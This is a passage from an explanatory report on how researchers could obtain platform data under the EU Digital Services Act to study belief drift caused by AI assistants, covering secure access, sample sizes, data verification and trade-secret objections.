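As the main safeguard, the regulator sets the conditions of access. It can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse the data but cannot take a copy away. Its operator must give each researcher a separate login and record who used the data. The Irish regulator can also withdraw access if researchers stop meeting the conditions, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* explains.

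Researchers can reduce the risk further by requesting less data. Detecting a shift of 0.05 SD with a single final measurement takes about 6,300 people per group, so a study comparing two versions of an assistant might need the histories of 13,000 people instead of millions. It may not need the text of their conversations either, since the company could share classifier labels like OpenAI's, linked to pseudonymous codes. The results would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, which the researchers could test on conversations from a few hundred users who agreed to share the text.

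Strict security also makes research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that contracts will prevent researchers from sharing the data with peer reviewers or anyone trying to reproduce the results. Because the companies produce the data, researchers also can't assume that a file is complete. Victor Alamercery, the Commission official who spoke in November, recommends comparing the data with other sources, such as transparency reports and court documents. For a drift study, donated histories would be a better check. If 300 users donate their records and the company's file leaves out a tenth of the items in them, the researchers will know that the company's exposure data are unreliable.

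The trade-secret objection is weaker. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing a request, though the regulator can require stricter security because of them. A drift study also needs little information that would help a competitor. To estimate the shift a system caused, researchers need to know who received each version and when, but not how the versions work. They would need more detail to explain why one version changed people more, but they could request it after finding a difference.

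### What researchers can study without access

Outside researchers can already measure fairly large effects in the weeks or few months after people start, stop or switch systems. They can alter feeds on desktop computers, follow the same people for years, and use bans or launches to look for population-wide changes. They can also build their own chatbot on a commercial model, decide how agreeable it is and how much it remembers, and keep every message. This may be the best way to study how an assistant's personality affects people, although paid participants may not confide in the chatbot as they would in an assistant they chose.

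Independent researchers mostly can't follow the same people from the day they join a platform, measure the effect of a change to a phone app, or detect shifts much smaller than 0.05 SD. They also have trouble recruiting people who have quit and the small group of very heavy users. These studies need the provider's records, and some also need the provider to run the experiment.

Even full access to a provider's data wouldn't show what long-standing users believed before they joined. A survey panel could record future users' beliefs now, but researchers would need members' permission to link their answers to any data a provider later shares.
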